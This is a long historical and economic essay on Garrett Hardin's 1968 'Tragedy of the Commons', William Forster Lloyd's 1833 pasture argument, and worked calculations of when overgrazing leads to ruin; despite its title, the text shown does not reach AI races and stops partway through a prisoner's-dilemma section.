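# Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons": its origins, its revisions, its politics and its use in debates about AI races

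## What the 1968 essay said and how it came to be read

"The Tragedy of the Commons" is an essay by the American biologist Garrett Hardin, published in *Science* on 13 December 1968. Hardin argued that people who share a resource without limits on how much each may take will ruin it, because each of them keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the damage. His example was a pasture open to all, where every herdsman keeps adding cattle until the pasture is ruined. Hardin wanted to limit the number of human births, and he thought that only compulsion would do it. People who use his title today usually mean that fisheries, roads and other shared resources tend to be overused, and they seldom have births in mind.

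### Hardin and the Utah address

Hardin (1915–2003) came to the study of population through laboratory ecology. He studied zoology at the University of Chicago under the ecologist Warder C. Allee and took a doctorate at Stanford in 1941. For his doctoral work, he grew single-celled organisms and watched how they responded to changes in their food and to the presence of other species, according to *Cold War Pastures* (Locher 2013), a history that draws on Hardin's archive. He then worked on algae at a Carnegie Institution laboratory where, according to the University of California's memorial notice, *Garrett James Hardin*, he realised that turning algae into food would not solve overpopulation. In 1946 he moved to the college that became the University of California, Santa Barbara, and taught there until he retired in 1978. He wrote a widely used biology textbook, became professor of human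 ecology in 1963 and campaigned for birth control and abortion. The guide to his papers, the Online Archive of California's *Hardin (Garrett) Papers, 1938-2003, bulk 1970-1999*, also lists eugenics, an end to foreign aid and limits on immigration among the causes he publicly supported.

The essay began as a speech that Hardin had to give in 1968 as retiring president of the Pacific Division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In a 1983 interview for The Garrett Hardin Society's *Garrett Hardin Oral History Project*, he recalled that he had forgotten about the speech until a telegram asking for his subject reached him on the way home from a tour of East Africa. He thought about it overnight and sent back the title "Not Peace, but Ecology".

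Hardin had trouble writing the essay. His second draft was usually his last, but by his 1983 count this paper went through at least seven versions. In *Extensions of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, Hardin (1998) mentioned six revisions, "each quite different from the one before". He had started from an assumption he took from Adam Smith, that separate self-interested decisions add up to the best result for everyone. He ended up agreeing with William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist whose 1833 lectures contained the example of the overstocked pasture.

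Hardin left two accounts of how coercion got into the text. In 1998 he wrote that he had scribbled in the proposal for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" after a final reading to family and friends, at a stopover on the drive to Utah. In the 1983 interview he said that coercion was already in the draft. His daughter Hyla objected to it, so he changed the wording to make it mutual, then sat up late rewriting about a third of the paper. The 1983 account is earlier and more detailed, so it is probably right that only the phrase was new that night. Compulsion was already a topic of debate. As Locher points out, the sociologist Kingsley Davis had defended coercive population measures in *Science* in November 1967, and Hardin was writing partly in Davis's support. Paul Ehrlich's best-seller *The Population Bomb* also appeared in 1968.

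Hardin spoke at Utah State University in Logan on 25 June 1968, for about an hour and a quarter. In 1983 he remembered the applause as "merely polite", but by 1998 he remembered the talk as a success. He sent the paper to *Science*, whose editor, Philip Abelson, accepted it but told him it was too long. Hardin decided he had written two papers, so he cut the typescript across the middle with scissors, put the first part aside and gave the rest a new introduction. The result filled six pages, and the 600 reprints ran out within weeks.

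### The argument in order

Hardin opened with the nuclear arms race, which two weapons experts had described as a dilemma with no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values. His simplest example of a problem without one was tick-tack-toe, where a player can't beat an opponent who understands the game perfectly except by going outside the game, such as by hitting the opponent over the head. He argued that the population problem has no technical solution either, and that new strains of wheat or farming the sea would not solve it.

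Hardin next argued that a finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop. He said the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's goal, the greatest good for the greatest number, cannot determine the right population size, because nobody can maximise two quantities at once. The largest possible population would have just enough food energy to stay alive, with none left for sport, music or other pleasures, so the best population is smaller than the largest. Hardin saw no reason to expect that families deciding for themselves would reach that size, and he blamed the popularity of Adam Smith's "invisible hand" for the belief that they would.

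Hardin uses the pasture to rebut the idea of the invisible hand. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from its sale but shares the effects of the extra overgrazing with everyone else. So he adds another, and so do all the others. Hardin saw the same thing happening in ocean fishing, in crowded national parks and in Leominster, Massachusetts, where the city had covered the downtown parking meters with plastic bags so that Christmas shoppers could park for free.

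Hardin described pollution as the pasture problem in reverse, since people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Each polluter's share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up his own waste. Private property can protect land, Hardin wrote, but no one can readily fence air and water, so these need coercive laws or taxes. He traced pollution to crowding, since a lone frontiersman could dirty a river and harm nobody, and concluded more generally that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system in which a person performs it.

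Hardin then turned to births. If the children of improvident parents starved, he argued, large families would bring their own punishment and the public would have no reason to interfere. He thought the welfare state removed that check, so he denied that families have a right to choose their own size, a right that some thirty nations had affirmed through the United Nations in late 1967.

He also ruled out persuasion. He argued that people who respond to appeals for restraint will have fewer children than people who ignore them, so over the generations such appeals breed conscience out of the population, and in the meantime they make people anxious. He proposed coercion "mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", like taxes and laws against bank robbery. Societies had already closed the commons in farmland and had begun to close it in waste disposal. He wrote that "freedom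 to breed will bring ruin to all", so the commons in breeding had to be closed next.

The pasture takes up very little of the essay. The legal historian Stuart Banner counts five short paragraphs in *The Banality of the Commons* (2018), and they total a little over 300 words. Hardin named no actual pasture in them. The subtitle, which later readers tend to forget, states that the population problem "requires a fundamental extension in morality".

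### Five terms

The essay's reception depends on a few terms that Hardin used loosely or not at all. A *commons* is a resource that several people have the right to use, whatever rules govern that use. The kitchen of a shared apartment is one, and Banner cites it as proof that everyone already knows the problem. *Open access* means that anyone may use a resource and no one can exclude or limit them; a toll-free highway comes close. *Common property* belongs to a defined group, which can exclude outsiders and set rules for its members, as the residents of an apartment block do with a swimming pool they own together.

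Hardin's pasture is "open to all", which makes it a case of open access. He called it a commons and left the impression that the two were the same. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, count this as one of his two basic conceptual mistakes. The other, in their view, was to treat the commons as a kind of resource. They would keep the word for the arrangements by which a community shares something, though most people use it more loosely.

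An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A driver who joins a traffic jam, for example, delays everyone behind without compensating them for the lost time. The herdsman's extra cow is another example. Economists trace the concept to Arthur Pigou, who developed it in the early twentieth century. *Enclosure* is the conversion of land under common rights into separately held private land. Neighbours enclose land on a small scale when they divide a shared back lawn into fenced gardens. Hardin stretched this word too, using "every new enclosure of the commons" to mean any new restriction, including those on noise and births.

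### From births to property

Readers soon overlooked the population argument, at least in law schools. Banner first read the essay as a law student in 1986, and the lesson for the class was that private property is better than an unmanaged commons. Nobody discussed population control. The class used Bruce Ackerman's *Economic Foundations of Property Law*, a 1975 collection of readings. Ackerman had included Hardin to help answer why the law should let one person exclude everyone else from a resource, when it could declare that all things belong to everybody. His introduction to the essay, written in 1974, only six years after *Science* published the piece, did not mention overpopulation. The text of Hardin that Florida State University's law school posted in August 2026 still starts at the pasture and leaves out the pages on population that come before it.

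Banner has two explanations for the change. Fear of overpopulation ran high from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s and then subsided, and Hardin was writing near the end of that period. Concern for the environment kept growing, and the pasture example applies to natural resources whether or not anyone worries about birth rates. The essay also gave property lawyers arguments they could use. Hardin had written that "private property, or something formally like it" averts the tragedy where food is concerned, and that private property with inheritance, though unjust, is preferable to ruin. A reader who began at the pasture and stopped before the section on breeding would find a fairly coherent argument about ownership but miss the essay's conclusion.

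None of this explains why lawyers and economists needed Hardin in particular, since the idea that people overuse what they own in common was centuries old and economists had stated it far more precisely by 1968. H. Scott Gordon had published a mathematical theory of overfishing in 1954, and Harold Demsetz had used externalities in 1967 to explain why some resources have individual owners and others do not. Hardin cited neither of them, apparently because he did not know their work. Locher found no economics on Hardin's pre-1968 reading lists. In a 1979 letter to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, Hardin said that he had read Gordon only after economists pointed him to the article, and that he thought his own reasoning went deeper.

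Banner suspects that this ignorance helped. Hardin wrote briefly and used no technical vocabulary and no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting one. Most of all, his title named a phenomenon that people had known about for a very long time but never named. Banner offers this as conjecture, but the way economists went on to cite the essay supports it fairly well.

Frischmann and colleagues found that few economists engaged with Hardin in the decade after the essay appeared, and they know of none who paid much attention to his case for government limits on births. Those who did mention him were borrowing his phrase. In 1975 J. H. Dales explained how a resource without clear property rights suffers overuse, congestion or extinction, and called this the tragedy of the commons, "to use Hardin's apt phrase". Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap referred to the essay in passing when they wrote about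 fisheries in 1982. Around the same time, other writers grouped Hardin with Demsetz and Ronald Coase, another theorist of property rights, as though all three were engaged in the same project. In 1989 one group of researchers credited him with documenting overexploitation, though he had offered only a few examples.

Locher dates the uptake earlier, with resource economists invoking the essay from the late 1960s. The disagreement is smaller than the dates suggest, because Locher also finds that these economists reasoned with models that went back to Gordon. In this account too, Hardin supplied the illustration and the name.

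The essay spread faster outside economics. Eighteen academic articles cited it within a year, and the *Washington Post* ran a shortened version in May 1969. It later appeared in more than 100 anthologies, and according to Distillations' *A Tragedy with No End* (2024), it is still one of the most-assigned texts in American universities. Unlike some other readers, environmentalists around the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, kept the essay's link to population when they applied its pasture example to the oceans and the atmosphere, though Locher thinks they missed the eugenics underneath it.

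The writers who did most to tie the essay to private ownership belonged to a movement of the 1970s and 1980s that called itself the "new resource economics". Its members wanted forests, pastures and groundwater to be privately owned. They knew that Hardin had also allowed for public control. For the national parks alone, he had listed sale to private owners, auctions, tests of merit, lotteries and queues. They kept private property as a remedy and dropped public management, which they regarded as a tool of special interests. Hardin complained in 1983, in the interview for The Garrett Hardin Society, that people on the right sometimes took him for a defender of the left, and vice versa.

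## Lloyd's 1833 argument about shared costs

Hardin took his pasture example from *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population*, which William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in the autumn of 1832 and published in 1833. Lloyd wanted to explain why poor labourers had large families when there was not enough work. He introduced the cattle example late in the argument, after simpler cases of people sharing a gain or a cost. The common he described was crowded and poor, and its cattle were thin, but it continued to feed them.

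### An Oxford professor and his subject

Lloyd (1794–1852) was the son of a country rector who had become a well-known private tutor. His elder brother Charles taught the future prime minister Robert Peel at Christ Church, Oxford, and rose to be bishop of Oxford. Lloyd also went to Christ Church, where he took first-class honours in mathematics in 1815 and lectured in the subject until the end of 1824. According to Moore and White's *Placing William Forster Lloyd in context* (2010), he then dropped out of sight for some years. He reappeared in 1830 with a study of corn prices at Oxford, and in 1832 he became Drummond Professor of Political Economy, a five-year post. It is unclear why the university chose him. *William Forster Lloyd, 1795-1852*, a profile on the history of economics site HET Website, notes that nothing connects him with either of his predecessors, Nassau Senior and Richard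 Whately.

Whately, who had set the tone for the subject at Oxford, belonged to a circle of reform-minded clergymen at Oriel College. Moore and White describe them as taking the ends of life from scripture and using economic science to work out the means. Poverty was a pressing issue in 1832. Farm labourers had rioted across southern England two years earlier, in the Captain Swing disturbances, and politicians were arguing about the Poor Law, under which parishes supported people who could not support themselves.

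Anyone lecturing on population at that time had to address Thomas Robert Malthus. He had argued in 1798 that population grows geometrically and food only arithmetically, so population always presses against the food supply until famine or war reduces it. Better farming and new colonies would only postpone this. Malthus granted that people could foresee the problem and have fewer children, and he thought this did slow growth in parts of Europe. But without reliable contraception, having fewer children meant having less sex, and he expected people to give in to passion too often for restraint to work. On this view, overpopulation was a failure of prudence. Lloyd accepted much of what Malthus said about population and food, but he doubted that imprudence was the explanation and set out to show that people who reasoned well could produce the same result.

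### Partners, purses and children

Lloyd started with two people who agree to work together and split what they produce. Each receives half of the extra product if he works harder and bears half of the loss if he slacks off, so his motive for effort is half of what it would be if he worked for himself. The fraction shrinks as partners are added, and each of ten partners would keep a tenth of what his extra effort produced. Among "a multitude", Lloyd said, the motive would have "no force whatever".

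The arithmetic alone does not establish Lloyd's conclusion, since a thousandth of a gain is still a gain. He also relied on a psychological claim. He thought that an interest below a certain size is too small for anyone to perceive, so it has no influence on the mind. Barnett (2021), in *William Forster Lloyd (1794–1852)*, finds early forms of behavioural economics in Lloyd's work, and this claim may be an example.

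Lloyd next imagined two people with a common purse, from which each may spend as he likes. A man who spends a guinea loses only half a guinea of his own, so he spends it with no more care than he would give to half a guinea if they had divided the money. When many people share the purse, nobody can feel the effect of a single purchase, and the motive to economise disappears. The purse resembles Hardin's pasture more closely than the partnership does. People spend too much from a common purse because each bears only part of the cost, whereas partners who split their product work too little because each gets only part of the gain from his effort.

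Lloyd then compared parents to the people with the purse. He said figuratively that children eat "at public tables". As Banner points out, parents in 1832 paid for nearly all of their children's food, so the cost they shared with others was in the labour market. Employed labourers generally had enough to eat and unemployed ones did not, so once all the jobs were taken, each additional worker meant that somebody would go hungry. That worker's parents had little reason to think it would be their own child, because labourers did not queue for jobs in a fixed order and no man held his job permanently. A newcomer's chances were as good as anyone's. Lloyd wrote that a father might know that the field of employment was full and still have no reason to expect that his children would fail to find their way into it.

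The comparison with a purse is loose, because parents do pay for a child until it can earn. The earlier a child went to work, the less of its cost fell on its parents, and the better the comparison held. HET Website summarises Lloyd as saying that industry often hired children more readily than adults because they were cheaper, and that a labourer with irregular work could treat his children as insurance against losing it. Lloyd also observed that middle-class families, who had steadier employment and some prospect of advancement, had fewer children. He could explain this difference by their circumstances. Malthus's theory of passion and weak judgment does not easily explain it, unless the middle classes had less passion or better judgment.

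This was Lloyd's answer to Malthus. He argued that when the duty to be prudent falls on society as a whole and on no one in particular, people can foresee the consequences of their actions and still behave as though they could not. Overcrowding therefore does not prove that a country's people are imprudent, because the fault may lie in "the constitution of the society" to which they belong.

He limited this claim to what the evidence can prove, and a reader could accept it and still think that many labourers were improvident. *Dear Prudence* (White 2011) attributes to him the stronger view that large families were a reasoned response, by people who were ignorant and uncertain about the future, to the incentives that existing institutions gave them. White adds that this view set Lloyd apart from Senior and Whately as well as from Malthus. If that view is right, there was little point in urging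 the poor to restrain themselves, and Lloyd apparently did regard such appeals as foolish.

### The point of saturation

Lloyd introduced the example of cattle by asking why those on a common were "so puny and stunted", and why the common itself was so much barer than the enclosed fields next to it. Hardin quoted the passage many years later, in an entry on the tragedy of the commons for the online encyclopedia at Econlib.

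Suppose a man's own field has just enough grass for his herd. If he adds an animal, it eats what his other animals would have eaten, and he is no better off. On a common, the new animal leaves less food for every herd, and each herd's loss is proportional to its size. If an owner has ten of the hundred animals on a common, his herd loses only about a tenth of what the new animal eats, and his neighbours' herds lose the rest. So he adds the animal, and since his neighbours are in the same position, they add theirs.

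Lloyd called the point at which an owner stops adding cattle the "point of saturation". He defined it as a barrier "depending on considerations of interest", beyond which no prudent man adds to his stock. Both private fields and commons have such a point, but it comes later on a common. To show why, he imagined adjoining pastures, each already fully stocked, whose owners throw them open to make one large common. EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* reprints the passage. The grass and the cattle are the same as before, and the owners are no greedier or more foolish, but the point of saturation moves at once because most of the grass an owner's extra animal eats now comes from his neighbours' share.

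The herds then grow until one more animal no longer profits its owner even on those terms, and they stay at that size. Lloyd concluded that a common must be "constantly stocked to the point of saturation", and he meant the labour market as well as the pasture. He wrote that a young animal starts to take its share of the pasture once it has teeth and can graze, and a child starts to take its share of the labour market once it has a pair of hands fit for work. As White explains, Lloyd expected wages to settle at subsistence because population grew so fast. A labourer on that wage is much like a stunted cow on a full common.

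Hardin tells a different story about the same pasture. In his version, the arrangement may work well enough for centuries because war, poaching and disease keep men and animals below the land's carrying capacity, the largest number it can support without being degraded. Then peace and stability arrive, the herds pass that limit, and the logic of the commons "remorselessly generates tragedy". Carrying capacity depends on the land, while Lloyd's point of saturation depends on when adding cattle stops paying an owner, so the two need not fall at the same number of cattle. If adding cattle stops paying while the grass can still recover, the common ends up crowded and poor, as Lloyd said, but if it goes on paying beyond that, the herdsmen may get Hardin's ruin. Which happens depends on the grass, the price of cattle and the cost of keeping them, and can't be determined from Lloyd's reasoning about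 shares alone.

Later readers have tended to credit Lloyd with Hardin's conclusion that the commons ends in ruin. HET Website says Lloyd predicted a commons "doomed by overgrazing" and used it to dispute Adam Smith's invisible hand, but it was Hardin who used the pasture against Smith. Banner, who follows the lectures page by page, finds Lloyd answering Malthus, and the pasture does not die in any of the passages that Banner and EncycloSearch quote. Hardin may have started the confusion himself. In the Econlib entry, he described a drought in the early 1970s in which overlarge herds wore out the soil and many cattle and people died. He then wrote that Lloyd had explained "such ruin" long before, after looking at the "recurring devastation" of English common pastures, although Lloyd had asked about thin cattle and short grass.

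### Hardin's "mathematical amateur"

In 1968 Hardin introduced Lloyd to the readers of *Science* as "a mathematical amateur". This was wrong, since Lloyd had a first in mathematics, had taught it at Oxford and was a professor when he gave the lectures. Hardin later called him a political economist at Oxford when writing for Econlib. Lloyd was an original economist. In a lecture on value, also published in 1833, he argued that a second ounce of food would matter less to a hungry man than the first, and that the man would part with it more easily. Economists now call this diminishing marginal utility, and it became central to their theory of prices. Hardly anyone noticed the lecture at the time. The American economist E. R. A. Seligman rediscovered Lloyd's work on value in 1903, and Hardin drew attention to the work on commons more than sixty years after that.

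Lloyd and Malthus differed more on poor relief. Lloyd spent much of his professorship on the Poor Law, publishing four lectures on it in 1835 and two on its justice in 1837. Barnett describes him as strongly in favour of supporting the poor. Nathaniel Wolloch notes in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons* (2018), a study of early economic writing about nature, that this was a departure from Malthus and from David Ricardo, the leading economist of the previous generation. Lloyd's position fits well with what he had said about population. If a labourer's poverty does not prove that he was imprudent, it is hard to justify refusing him help as a penalty for imprudence.

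Hardin, by contrast, blamed the welfare state for large families. Banner thinks Lloyd would have replied that abolishing it would leave things "just the same", because parents would still send their children into a labour market open to everyone. That seems right about the labour market, but "just the same" may be too strong. A parish that pays for children's food literally provides the public table, and by Lloyd's own reasoning about the purse, that should weaken the motive for prudence a little more. An opponent of relief could have used that reasoning against him. Lloyd supported relief anyway, evidently for reasons of justice as well as incentives.

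Hardin and Lloyd both doubted that appeals to conscience would reduce births. Hardin worried about the effect of such appeals over many generations, but Lloyd saw a problem in the present one, because a sensible labourer who thought the matter through would find little reason for restraint. Lloyd's argument led him to consider institutions, and White connects it with Lloyd's remarks on property rights as a key to understanding poverty.

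### The idea before Lloyd

People had complained about shared property long before 1832. Aristotle wrote that what is common to the greatest number gets the least care, because everyone thinks chiefly of his own. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas added that where many people are responsible for something, each leaves the work to somebody else. In an essay posted by The Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin called Aristotle's remark true but "not forceful enough", because Aristotle had not explained or measured the choice that each person faces. This is a fair criticism of Aristotle, who was writing about neglect rather than how much people take, but it does not apply to Lloyd, who had measured the choice in halves.

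English writers on farming came closer to Hardin's example of the pasture. Banner has collected a good number of them, most of whom wanted landowners to enclose the commons. Walter Blith complained in 1652 that on "Unlimited Commons" every man puts on as many animals as he can get, and so overstocks the land. Every four or five years, he said, disease swept through the sheep and wiped out all that the greedier owners had gained at their neighbours' expense, so that in the end almost nobody profited. He reckoned that a pasture worth three hundred pounds as a common would be worth nearly a thousand if its owner enclosed it. Arthur Young, a prolific agricultural writer, complained similarly in 1794 about the "disorder in stocking" on common land, which he blamed on avarice and the wish to get rich at once.

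Others applied the idea to different resources. In 1726 Richard Bradley described people living near forests who cut down oaks only twenty or thirty years old to save the price of a little firewood or a tool. He wanted the forests divided up and privately owned. The philosopher John Locke applied a version of the idea to America, where he thought an acre lying waste in common yielded less than a tenth as much as an enclosed, cultivated acre of the same quality. In a 1786 tract on the poor laws, the physician Joseph Townsend treated it as common knowledge: "our commons, without stint, starve all our cattle". A stint is a fixed limit on the number of animals each holder of common rights may graze, so Townsend's complaint does not necessarily apply to commons that had one.

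These writers are good evidence of what educated people believed, but much less reliable on how commons worked. Most of them were campaigning for enclosure, and defenders of the commons replied at the time that established rules governed their use. Lloyd was not well placed to check these accounts. *Fallacy of the Commons* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that Lloyd could write as he did only because enclosure had by then destroyed nearly all the real commons.

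Banner concludes from this record that the inefficiency of common ownership was widely recognized well before Lloyd, and that Lloyd's contribution was to treat population as another case of it. Wolloch looks at roughly the same centuries and finds no tragedy of the commons in them. He is looking for the belief that a growing population can permanently deplete irreplaceable natural resources, which he thinks is modern. Economic writers before the nineteenth century mostly worried that people were using too little of nature. In 1621 the merchant Thomas Mun ridiculed keeping woods to look at when they could become ships, and the French finance minister Jacques Necker later complained about parks and gardens that no one would ever plough. The naturalist Buffon wrote about how to manage forests, but he also held that however much people wasted, they never reduced the total quantity of life. Governments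 did regulate timber closely, but Wolloch argues that they were protecting local supplies of wood for people to use and seldom thought about nature for its own sake.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two historians are asking different questions. Locke, for example, was both the critic of common ownership whom Banner cites and the man Wolloch describes, who regarded land left to nature as waste. Blith and Young also fit either account, because they objected to overstocking for reducing the land's output. They wanted more meat and wool from the land and did not want to leave any of it to nature.

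Wolloch and Banner disagree about Lloyd himself. Wolloch calls the cattle "no more than a simile" in a discussion of child labour and the condition of the working class, and denies that Lloyd had a detailed theory like Hardin's. Banner says that Lloyd and Hardin made the same point about population, and that Lloyd made it more thoroughly. Lloyd's wording supports Banner. He wrote that the field for the employment of labour "is in fact a common", which does not read like a simile, and he would hardly have needed to work out what happens when several full pastures become one if the cattle were only an illustration. But Wolloch is right that Lloyd was not worried about the grass. Lloyd described the mechanism that Hardin used and applied it to births, but his argument did not include the permanent damage to the land that made Hardin call it a tragedy.

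## The herdsman's calculation and when it leads to ruin

Hardin claimed more than Lloyd had. He wrote that herdsmen who share a pasture keep adding cattle "without limit" until they ruin it, and he supported this with a short calculation. The calculation contains a mistake that is easy to fix. The corrected version explains why herdsmen keep too many cattle, but it also implies that they eventually stop adding more. Whether they ruin the pasture first depends partly on things Hardin left out, such as the cost of keeping a cow.

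### Plus one and a fraction of minus one

Hardin valued the herdsman's proceeds from one more animal at nearly +1 and his share of the extra overgrazing at "only a fraction of -1", so the herdsman always gains by adding the animal.

Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and each extra animal gains its owner 1 but does damage of 1, split equally among all ten. An owner who adds an animal loses 0.1 from the damage, so he is 0.9 ahead. The other nine lose 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, so the group breaks even. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 from his own and loses 0.1 for each of the ten animals, so he ends up no better or worse off.

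An extra animal leads to tragedy only if it does more damage than it is worth. Suppose the animal is worth 1 to its owner and does total damage *d*, shared equally among *n* herdsmen. The owner gains 1 − *d*/*n*, so he adds the animal whenever *d* is less than *n*. The group gains 1 − *d*, so it loses whenever *d* is more than 1. Self-interest therefore leads herdsmen into a loss only when *d* is between 1 and *n*. With ten herdsmen and *d* = 3, the owner gains 0.7 while the others lose a total of 2.7, and if all ten add an animal, each ends up 2 worse off. With *d* = 12, the owner's share of the damage would be 1.2, so he would not add the animal.

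Hardin may not have meant the −1 to be in the same units as the +1. In his later entry for Econlib, the herdsman asks his question only once the herds have reached the pasture's carrying capacity, when an extra animal might well do more harm than it is worth, which would put *d* above 1. But Hardin gave no reason why *d* should stay below *n*, and *d* changes as the herds grow. The first cow on an empty pasture takes food from no other, while the hundredth takes food from ninety-nine others and gets little herself. Hardin's herdsman gains nearly +1 however crowded the pasture is, and he apparently spends nothing on raising the animal.

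### A pasture in numbers

Suppose each animal is worth 100 − *N* when *N* animals are grazing, and costs 20 to keep. The profit on each animal is 80 − *N*, so the whole herd earns *N*(80 − *N*). This is highest at 40 animals, which earn 40 each, or 1,600 in all. With 39 or 41 animals, the total is 1,599.

Now suppose several owners use the pasture and each decides for himself. An owner with *x* animals earns *x*(80 − *N*). If he adds one, he makes about 80 − *N* on the new animal, but each of the *x* he already has loses 1 in value because the pasture is more crowded. His gain is therefore about 80 − *N* − *x*. He keeps adding animals until this gain falls to zero, which happens when *x* = 80 − *N*. If *n* owners have equal herds, each has *N*/*n* animals, so *N*/*n* = 80 − *N*, and the total is *N* = 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

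| Owners | Animals on the pasture | Profit per animal | Joint profit | Profit per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 1,422 | 711 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 9 | 72 | 8 | 576 | 64 |
| 99 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 63 | 0.64 |

Economists call such a resting point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only his own choice. When three owners keep 20 animals each, every owner earns 400. If one switches to 19 or 21 while the others keep 20, he earns 399.

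The condition on *d* gives the same answer. When *N* animals are grazing, a new one brings its owner about 80 − *N* and reduces the value of each of the *N* others by 1, so the damage is *N*/(80 − *N*) times the gain. That ratio reaches 1 at 40 animals, where the group should stop. It reaches 3 at 60 animals, where three owners stop, and 9 at 72, where nine owners stop. The tragedy consists of the animals added between 40 and the number at which the owners stop.

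The total never passes 80, however many owners there are, because at 80 an animal is worth exactly the 20 it costs. Hardin was right that a herdsman's share of the damage shrinks as the number of herdsmen grows. But even a man who bears none of the damage has no reason to keep an animal that is worth less than it costs. So the herds stop growing at something like Lloyd's point of saturation, instead of growing "without limit". By then the pasture is crowded and the owners make almost nothing.

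This result does not depend on the particular numbers. In *Common Property Resources*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2005) gives a general version for any pasture where each additional cow adds less milk than the one before. With *n* owners, herdsmen stop adding cows when the price of a cow equals a weighted average of two quantities: the average milk per cow, with weight (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the extra milk that the last cow adds to the total, with weight 1/*n*. A sole owner considers only the extra milk. When there are many owners, nearly all the weight is on the average, which stays high long after additional cows have stopped adding much milk.

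Dasgupta's pasture is closed to outsiders, but its owners still overstock it if nothing limits how many animals each of them keeps. He finds three ways to bring the herd back to its best size. Four owners, who would otherwise keep 64 animals between them, could limit each owner to 10, charge 30 per animal and share the proceeds equally, or divide the land into four fenced plots. All three lead to a herd of 40, as long as fences cost nothing and dividing the land doesn't make it less productive. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to prefer compulsion to private property or to an agreement among neighbours. Dasgupta points out that the choice depends on whether the owners can trust a court to protect their plots or trust one another to keep to the limit.

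### When the grass fails

The pasture in the example has the same amount of grass every season, so nobody can ruin it. Whether ruin follows in other cases depends on how fast the grass grows back.

Suppose the pasture's carrying capacity is 75 animals. Three owners with 60 animals between them, or nine with 72, would lose much of the possible profit, but the grass could still recover. Sixteen owners would keep just over 75 animals and start to wear out the grass. If each animal cost 30 to keep instead of 20, the total could never exceed 70, so any number of owners could share the pasture safely. If each cost only 10, nine owners would keep 81 and exceed the limit, even though they were no greedier than before.

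Exceeding the pasture's limit may not destroy it. As the grass thins, cattle gain less weight and are worth less, so the owners may cut their herds and the pasture may settle into a poorer but stable state. They destroy it only if grazing remains worthwhile until the grass is too thin to regrow, for instance because the soil has washed away.

Dasgupta showed in 1982 that an open-access resource survives if harvesting it costs enough relative to what it is worth. He thinks this is why the tropical rainforests were safe until the chainsaw arrived, and why ocean fisheries were safe until boats had equipment for tracking shoals and trawling the sea bottom. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) studies a population that harvests a renewable resource over time. If the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting, the resource survives without management, and people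 harvest it at the rate they would have chosen together. If the population is large, Hardin's tragedy follows. A more productive ecosystem can support more people before this happens. Population growth, cheaper harvesting or a sudden fall in productivity can each bring about the tragedy where the resource was previously safe.

This is fairly close to Hardin's account of a pasture that lasts for centuries until numbers rise. Ruin is therefore one of several possible outcomes, but Hardin presented it as the only one. Dasgupta calls grazing land a "most unfortunate example" for Hardin to have chosen. He supposes that Hardin was really thinking of the atmosphere and the open seas, where Dasgupta believes the tragedy is happening now.

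### Gordon's fishermen

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), H. Scott Gordon argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent here means what a resource produces beyond the cost of the labour and equipment used on it. The 1,600 that a sole owner earns from the pasture in the example is rent.

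Gordon reasoned that if nobody owns a fishing ground, any profit attracts more boats until the average boat's catch only just covers its expenses. "This is why fishermen are not wealthy", he wrote, although the sea's fisheries are so rich. Karpoff (2021) quotes this passage in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, which compares Hardin with the economists who preceded him. One of them, Anthony Scott, pointed out in 1955 that a single owner with the right to keep others out would solve the problem.

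The number of users is fixed in Dasgupta's pasture, but in Gordon's fishery it grows as long as there is profit to be made. Copeland and Taylor, in *Trade tragedy and the commons*, credit Gordon with the first complete analysis of open access. Dasgupta and colleagues consider his account informal and complete it by adding a small cost of entry. In the example, each of *n* owners earns 6,400/(*n* + 1)². If it costs 64 to join, owners arrive until there are nine of them. If it costs 1, they arrive until there are seventy-nine, with one animal each. In both cases each owner only recovers what he paid to join, so no rent is left.

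Gordon and Hardin also disagree about what is lost. Gordon's fishermen may go on earning nothing forever while the fish survive. Karpoff thinks Hardin missed this because he was looking for physical ruin, and that the loss of value is the more general problem. The loss begins with only two users, who together earn 1,422 from a pasture that would have earned one user 1,600. It can also continue while the resource is physically healthy. The pasture produces the most in total with 50 animals, which are worth 2,500 together, but they cost 1,000 to keep, so they bring in less profit than 40 would. Karpoff makes the same complaint about officials who manage fisheries for the largest sustainable catch and ignore the cost of catching the fish.

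Karpoff's best practical example is the fishing zone that the United States established in 1976, which extended 200 miles from its coast. Supporters expected fish stocks to recover once foreign fleets had gone, but overfishing continued because most of the fisheries were still open to any American boat. Gordon's model predicts this, since American boats would replace the foreign ones. Karpoff argues that officials were surprised because they had read Hardin and not Gordon, but this is harder to establish.

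Open access has produced physical ruin as well. Karpoff lists the North Atlantic cod, Alaska king crab and Peruvian anchovy fisheries among those that collapsed from overharvesting. Gordon's model allows for this, because a fishery where boats just break even may have plenty of fish or very few, depending on the price of fish and the cost of catching them.

### How far it is a prisoner's dilemma

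In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Confessing is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, because each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does. So both confess, and both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

People often describe Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the corrected calculation has that form. If *d* is fixed at a value between 1 and *n*, a herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 − *d*/*n* whether or not anyone else adds one.

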